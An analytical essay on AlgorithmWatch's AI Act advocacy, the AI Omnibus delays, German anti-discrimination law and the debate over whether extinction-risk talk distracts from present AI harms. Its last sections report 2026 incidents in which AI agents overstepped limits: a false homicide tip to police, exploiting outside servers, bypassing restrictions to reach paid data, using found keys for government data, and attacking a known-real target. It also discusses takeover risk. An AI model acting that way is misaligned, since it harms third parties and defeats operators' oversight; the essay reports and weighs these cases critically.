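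The fourth demand is based on who is able to act. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on a large company's model can test its own product, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. A disclaimer that passes all responsibility to the small firm therefore gives it a duty it cannot fulfil. AlgorithmWatch added that businesses and authorities using such models also remain responsible. This follows the ADM manifesto's idea of shared responsibility but goes a little further in dividing that responsibility, since each party answers for what it controls.

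The Act adopted part of this. Its duties cover models as well as finished products, and providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models and report serious incidents. But the Act still gives the disclaimer some effect. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must help with documents and technical access. Under the current wording, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, though it keeps its separate duties for the underlying model.

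Spielkamp called the provisions "rather minimal" in December 2023. He had wanted stronger rights for the people affected, protection for click workers and accountability along the whole supply chain. He welcomed the energy rule as transparency. That description is generous, because the Act requires providers to document a model's energy consumption for the authorities but not to publish it. The coalition also pointed out that the rule leaves out water and minerals.

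### Lobbying and the industry's case

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* reported that 86% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence, also noted that the French company Mistral had put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state, in charge of its EU relations. France, Germany and Italy were then resisting rules for large models. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act about to finally become law?* (2024) mentioned allegations of industry lobbying and a conflict of interest behind France's position.

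The share of meetings measures access rather than influence, and company lobbying does not explain the whole result. Müller blamed the final compromise on national governments and "law enforcement lobbies", which fits the exceptions for police and migration better than lobbying by Silicon Valley does. The high-risk filter is the clearest case of a change that industry wanted and got.

Meyer (2023) reports in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the filter but warned that strict obligations would slow innovation and drive companies and talent out of Europe. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies, said lawmakers should have waited until they understood what they were regulating. A representative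 of European AI start-ups disagreed and said the provisions for smaller firms would strengthen those firms.

Castro's argument has some force for general-purpose AI, which changed greatly while the EU was negotiating. It is weaker for credit scoring or hiring software, whose problems were well known by then. Nobody can yet test the forecast of an exodus against the high-risk duties, because they still do not apply.

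### What the AI Omnibus changed

They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

The European Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and lighten regulatory burdens. The text of the law gives more specific reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, many national authorities were not ready, and companies would have faced much higher costs. Late standards are a real difficulty, since a developer who must make a system "accurate" needs to know how an inspector will measure accuracy.

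AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by nine organisations, accepts that the standards were missing but says the Commission should have worked on them in time instead of reopening the law. The groups object that people will go without the Act's protection for longer while companies and authorities already use such systems. They also fear a precedent, because a company that dislikes a new law may now hope to weaken it before it applies. The same groups had urged Parliament and the member states to reject the deal of 7 May 2026 in Amnesty International's *EU*.

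Late standards do not explain every change. The Commission had proposed that providers no longer have to register listed systems they declare not high-risk. The final law keeps the duty but shortens the entry to cut costs, so outsiders have less information to check a company's claim. Employers and other deployers must still help their staff learn about AI, but need not ensure any particular level of knowledge. The European Trade Union Confederation criticised this, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*.

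AlgorithmWatch's position on sensitive data is harder to defend. The Omnibus lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, if no other data will do and they delete it afterwards. AlgorithmWatch warns that this could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. But measuring whether hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority requires some information about ethnicity. OpenSCHUFA itself asked volunteers for their country of birth to test for bias, though they chose to give it.

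The Omnibus also added protection by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. AlgorithmWatch called the harms severe but objected that lawmakers had added the bans to a proposal they had presented as technical simplification.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a retail chain in Germany buys software that ranks job applicants, and a 58-year-old woman is rejected. The Act's duties apply only if the software counts as AI, meaning that it infers how to produce its output. A filter that discards everyone with more than 25 years' experience, using a rule a manager typed in, would probably fall outside the Act, even though it would still be automated decision-making and would also reject her.

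If the software does infer its rankings, it is high-risk, because recruitment is on the list. The filter for providers doesn't help the software company, since ranking people by their personal data is almost certainly profiling. The company must then manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The chain must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it uses the software on them. *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, part of Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act, reproduces the clause that requires the chain to tell applicants.

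The retail chain does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, limits that duty to public bodies, private entities providing public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services, so a private hospital that used the same software to hire nurses would probably need an assessment. The coalition's demand would have covered both the hospital and the chain.

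The applicant can ask the chain to explain what part the software played in the decision and what the main reasons were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this right applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas the corresponding GDPR rule covers only fully automated decisions. In this respect, Article 86 matches Spielkamp's broad definition of ADM. She can also complain to the supervisory authority, but she cannot demand the job or the other applicants' records.

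The date from which she can do this is less clear than headlines about the delay suggest. The duties of the software company and the chain begin on 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. Until a court decides, the chain can argue that she has no claim yet.

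She may have none later either. The Act exempts systems put on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly, and the exemption covers deployers as well as providers. The Omnibus clarifies that the relevant date is when the first unit of a model went on sale. If the software company sold its first copy in 2026 and never significantly changed the design, the chain could buy another copy in 2029 and still owe her nothing under these rules. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. Since software changes often, much will depend on what counts as a significant change.

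### Hiring software and Germany's equal treatment law

AlgorithmWatch began working on hiring without waiting for the Act. AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss organisation, spent three years in FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination by recruitment software, according to its *Discrimination through AI hiring tools*. The project produced tools and recommendations for fairer recruitment. WIDE+'s *Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* presents findings from research with 167 people at higher risk of discrimination. Research with such a group can show how automated rejection affects its members, but not how often it happens across the labour market.

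An explanation is more useful if the applicant can act on it. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) already forbids employers to discriminate by age, including when software makes the choice. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Discrimination* describes a case much like hers, in which a system that ignores age may still reject older people because it counts years of work experience, a proxy for age. German law also forbids this kind of indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it, so the main difficulty is discovering and proving it. As with credit scores, a pattern shows only across many people, but under the AGG only those affected can sue.

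AlgorithmWatch therefore wants associations to be able to sue, as they can under a Berlin state law, and wants affected people and anti-discrimination bodies to get more information. Writing for 21 organisations, AlgorithmWatch (2023) also asked the government to extend the AGG explicitly to partly and fully automated decisions. Of these proposals, letting associations sue would help the rejected applicant most, because an association can gather many cases and pay for an expert. Employers could reasonably object that a gap between age groups does not prove discrimination, and a court would still have to examine the reasons for it.

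The German cabinet adopted a draft reform of the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) on 6 May 2026. Loschelder's *Regierungsentwurf zur AGG-Reform* (2026) explains that it would give people longer to make a claim and bring German law into line with several EU directives. In April, GFF (2026), a German civil rights organisation that brings test cases, had welcomed plans to give the federal anti-discrimination agency a stronger role in court but saw no initiative beyond what the directives require. BAGSO, which represents organisations of older people, called for the law to cover all automated decision procedures and for associations to have the right to sue. The Bundestag began its debate in June. On 1 July, AlgorithmWatch's entry in the parliament's Lobbyregister, *Novellierung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes (AGG)* (2026), still listed closing the gaps on algorithmic discrimination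 as its aim.

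## The argument that fear of extinction distracts from present harm

Cases like that of the 58-year-old job applicant rarely make headlines, and Spielkamp thinks talk about the end of humanity is partly to blame. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. According to the distraction argument, focusing on that risk takes attention and resources away from the harm AI does today. Spielkamp and AlgorithmWatch have made this argument since 2023, but their view of the risk itself has changed.

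### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of powerful AI systems. AlgorithmWatch refused to support it. Spielkamp said that horror scenarios were "designed to distract us" from dangers that needed immediate action, and that they drew attention to "extremely unrealistic risks", such as systems getting out of control. AlgorithmWatch traced the scenarios to longtermism, the view that our decisions now should give great weight, or the most weight, to effects on the far future. It still called the new models a huge step forward and said that "gigantic calculators" would be the wrong name for them.

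Angela Müller gave separate reasons for refusing. She argued that a pause would not undo the effects the models were already having and would strengthen the companies' monopoly on defining "ethical" AI. Someone who believes that AI could kill everybody can accept both points.

The tone was different in September 2025, when Michele Loi wrote the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch with Müller and Spielkamp. They said that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but objected to the outsized attention given to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities. They found three faults in how people argue about it.

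- **Determinism.** People treat AGI as something that is bound to arrive, so the only question left is how to make it safe. Whether anyone wants it drops out of the debate.
- **False precision.** Experts' guesses about an unprecedented event pass for measured probabilities.
- **False neutrality.** Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so a programme to prevent it looks unpolitical. But its arithmetic favours what people can count and gives little weight to dignity or justice.

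The charge of determinism fits some targets better than others. Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. They also cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development as a pessimistic version of the same mistake. But anyone who demands a shutdown must think that people can still choose, as must the signatories of the pause letter.

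Spielkamp alone wrote the third text, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("Artificial intelligence is not a natural event"), a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org (Spielkamp, 2026). He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development and warned that a swarm of AI agents could otherwise take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Spielkamp mocked the press coverage but conceded that today's generative AI can act more autonomously than a pocket calculator and that the risk of it doing damage is growing markedly. He described autonomy as a range of technical abilities, not a matter of yes or no.

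He denied that this makes the machines responsible. He quoted Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who points out that hacking, acquiring resources and self-improvement all require computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. Giving an AI agent wide powers and no supervision is therefore a failure of management. Spielkamp compared AI with nuclear weapons, which have brought humanity close to disaster more than once. People responded by trying to build mechanisms to prevent a nuclear war, and nobody concluded that the weapons had got out of control and were to blame.

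In 2023 Spielkamp treated loss of control as a far-fetched idea that diverted attention from the companies' responsibility. By 2026 he was treating it as something companies could cause and should answer for. The nuclear comparison slightly supports his opponents' case, because governments built those mechanisms out of fear of a catastrophe that had not happened.

### Is attention scarce?

The distraction argument has four premises:

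1. Public attention, money and lawmakers' time are scarce.
2. Talk of extinction takes them away from present harm.
3. The probabilities behind that talk are guesswork.
4. The talk serves the companies that build AI.

The premise that extinction risk is guesswork matters because, if the danger were real and larger than present harms, it would make sense to shift attention to it. The benefit companies get from talk of extinction could explain why the talk persists, but it could not show that the danger is unreal.

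Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two ways that concern about extinction could affect attention to discrimination. If society has a fixed amount of concern for AI, time spent on extinction is taken from discrimination. But alarm about extinction may also persuade people that AI matters in general, and some of the new attention then goes to discrimination. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with research on existential risk, calls this an empirical question. He cites an early study by Grunewald, who found that attention to and resources for AI ethics rose during 2023, after the pause letter. The letter may not have caused the rise, because much else happened that year, including the release of GPT-4.

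The best reply is that some resources are fixed. The negotiators of the AI Act had a limited number of meetings, and an authority with ten inspectors can't assign all of them to two problems at once. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), who criticise the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, accept part of this. Their example is removing bias from training data, which may reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral about the pause letter, but here they concede a point to the other side.

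### Does extinction talk take attention from present harm?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about either existential risks, immediate harm such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

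If the distraction argument holds for individuals, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harm lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference. The adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a gap that large, after a correction for the many comparisons.

| Rating of immediate harm | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
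| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is a drop. It just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants still considered immediate harm more likely than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

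This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But participants saw five headlines once, whereas the argument concerns years of coverage. They could also rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, while a parliament has to decide which to debate. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

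The evidence about lawmakers consists of examples, some of which support the argument and some of which count against it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, recalls that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in September 2023. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had written, and some months later, by his account, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act. Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Open Philanthropy is a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and calculation. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI.

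Swoboda and colleagues answer this argument with the example of California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

None of these examples shows what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The adviser's presence in Heinrich's office proves access, but not that the senator neglected discrimination as a result. Extinction also played little part in the reasons governments and companies gave for weakening the AI Act. The premise may still be true of research money. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety, but they do not show that the foundation would otherwise have spent it on research on discrimination.

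### Guesswork, and 80 million expected deaths

Loi and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise estimates of the probability of extinction. Unlike a coin landing heads, human extinction by AI has no measurable frequency, so a figure of 1% or 5% expresses somebody's belief. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Their review does not cover work published after their search in September 2024, or the books, blogs and reports in which much of the debate takes place.

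The position paper mainly criticizes how longtermists use such guesses. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 100 million lives in expectation, which outweighs the benefit of any hospital or anti-discrimination law. Assuming a larger future population widens the gap. Loi and colleagues conclude that dialogue is impossible as long as this method dominates, because its design lets it override every present concern.

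But fear of extinction does not need those future people. About 8 billion people are alive now. If AI has a 1% chance of killing them all, the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000.

A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, without counting future generations. At a chance of one in ten thousand, the figure would still be 800,000. Even someone who cares only about people alive today therefore has reason to worry, so an objection to longtermism does not show that the risk can be ignored. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter, and they distinguish that claim from longtermism's method.

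One of the paper's two replies is that the 1% is a guess, so the 80 million is too. This is correct, and the problem is worse for proposed remedies. A measure that lowered the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, but nobody can measure whether it has lowered the chance. Still, not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. The chance of nuclear war can't be estimated reliably either, and Spielkamp approves of efforts to prevent it.

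Loi and colleagues' other reply is that basic rights are side-constraints, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain. On this view, for example, a government may not put everyone's computers under surveillance, even if that might slightly reduce the risk of a rogue AI. The reply is a strong argument against such trades, though the people an AI catastrophe would kill also have rights. It gives much less guidance on how to divide a budget, since paying researchers to test whether a model evades supervision violates nobody's rights.

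Loi and colleagues also argue that the calculations neglect slower routes to disaster. Human rights violations could erode democracy, governments could then fail to cooperate, and humanity would be unable to deal with threats to its existence. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI that pursues the wrong goals, which is itself an estimate not based on any observed frequency. In research on existential risk, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar case that today's harm can worsen other threats to humanity. If so, protecting rights now also reduces long-term risk, and the two camps have less to disagree about. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

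### Does the talk serve the companies?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, put this premise most sharply in an April 2026 article under his own name. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to delay regulation by asking for more research instead of attacking the findings. Other industries copied them. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI companies found a new tactic. They direct attention to a future threat instead of casting doubt on present harm. This makes today's problems look small and lets the companies present themselves as the only people able to control their product. He notes that none of the executives who signed the pause letter stopped work.

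He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired. Loi and colleagues add a financial reason. In their view, talk of superintelligence costs a company nothing in the near term, because either AI stays controllable and profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter.

The tobacco comparison is weak in one respect, because a company that declares its product dangerous invites regulation. Swoboda and colleagues call this a risky strategy for that reason, and Kayser-Bril half acknowledges the problem when he remarks that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. For example, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a widely signed statement on extinction, helped to draft the California bill that Newsom vetoed. According to Bareis and colleagues, the bill would have required safety tests and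 made large companies legally liable. Newsom objected partly because of the burden on companies. In this case, fear of catastrophe led to a demand for liability, which Spielkamp also wants, and concern for business helped defeat it.

The remaining defence is that a warning can be both sincere and profitable. Spielkamp made roughly this argument in September 2026, when he quoted the technology critic Brian Merchant. Merchant had asked whether the latest alarms were hype to drive up valuations, "doom marketing", a real threat to infrastructure or a sign that AI companies have too much power, and concluded that they were all of these. This is more persuasive than the 2023 claim that the scenarios were designed to distract, because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives.

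### The 2023 claim after the incidents of 2026

Anthropic published a report on 9 October 2026 about unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing and sent the police a made-up tip about a person seen in the area. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police treated the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Other Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or bypassed restrictions to reach paid data.

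OpenAI had similar trouble. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company's agents used developer keys they had found to access US Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, its second halt in three months, and resumed on 1 October. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

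Paul Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them cannot (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He later put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said he spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

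These events count heavily against Spielkamp's 2023 claim that systems getting out of control was extremely unrealistic. By 2026, systems were doing things their operators had neither ordered nor noticed. But the events do not show that extinction is likely. Anthropic judged that in its earlier incidents, during cybersecurity tests, the models had acted wrongly but within a narrow scope. The models kept to the exercises they were given, did not coordinate with one another and did not hide what they had done. Christiano's 10% is also still a personal estimate, although he has seen far more capable systems than anyone had in 2023.

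The idea that warnings cost companies nothing is also weaker now, because a training pause and a delayed release are expensive, and Christiano's proposal would cost OpenAI more. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano's view that the industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to make the risk acceptable. Scepticism about catastrophe did not free any attention for present harm in Washington either. President Trump considers fears about AI overblown, and he said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

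The division between present harm and loss of control also looks less useful. A false tip in a murder inquiry is a present harm. In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police point out that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". A rule that made companies monitor their agents would help against both these errors and more dangerous ones.

Müller's objection to the pause letter has held up better. No public authority set the conditions for OpenAI's pause. The company chose when to stop and said it would resume when it was confident of its own safeguards.

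Spielkamp's argument about responsibility has grown stronger, because each incident involved identifiable human failures. Anthropic left a gap in its instructions to Haiku and took two months to notice the result. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in the cybersecurity tests, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta blamed a similar intrusion on an outside tester's faulty set-up.

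Human failure is only part of the explanation, however. Anthropic altered a record of one test to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Unlike a nuclear warhead, such a model can look for a way around its safeguards. Companies may want to control it but not know how, in which case the responsible decision is not to run it, or to run it without internet access. Swoboda and colleagues raise a related objection to arguments like Dignum's. If every disaster counts as human error, the claim that human error causes disasters is true by definition, and people still have to study how a system might escape to know which errors to prevent.

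For a court, though, it is enough that somebody was responsible. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Spielkamp asked why American prosecutors, who have threatened activists with long prison terms under strict computer crime laws, were apparently not pursuing OpenAI, and wrote that Altman and his staff should have to face the possibility of jail. A criminal case would be difficult if it required proof that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in. A negligence claim for damages would not need that proof, and it would give companies a reason to supervise their agents before anything goes wrong. Such liability suits cases like Hugging Face, where there is a victim, a defendant and a working court. It would work poorly for the takeover Christiano describes, because nobody could sue afterwards. Preventing a takeover would require checks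 before a system runs, which AlgorithmWatch already demands for software that ranks job applicants.
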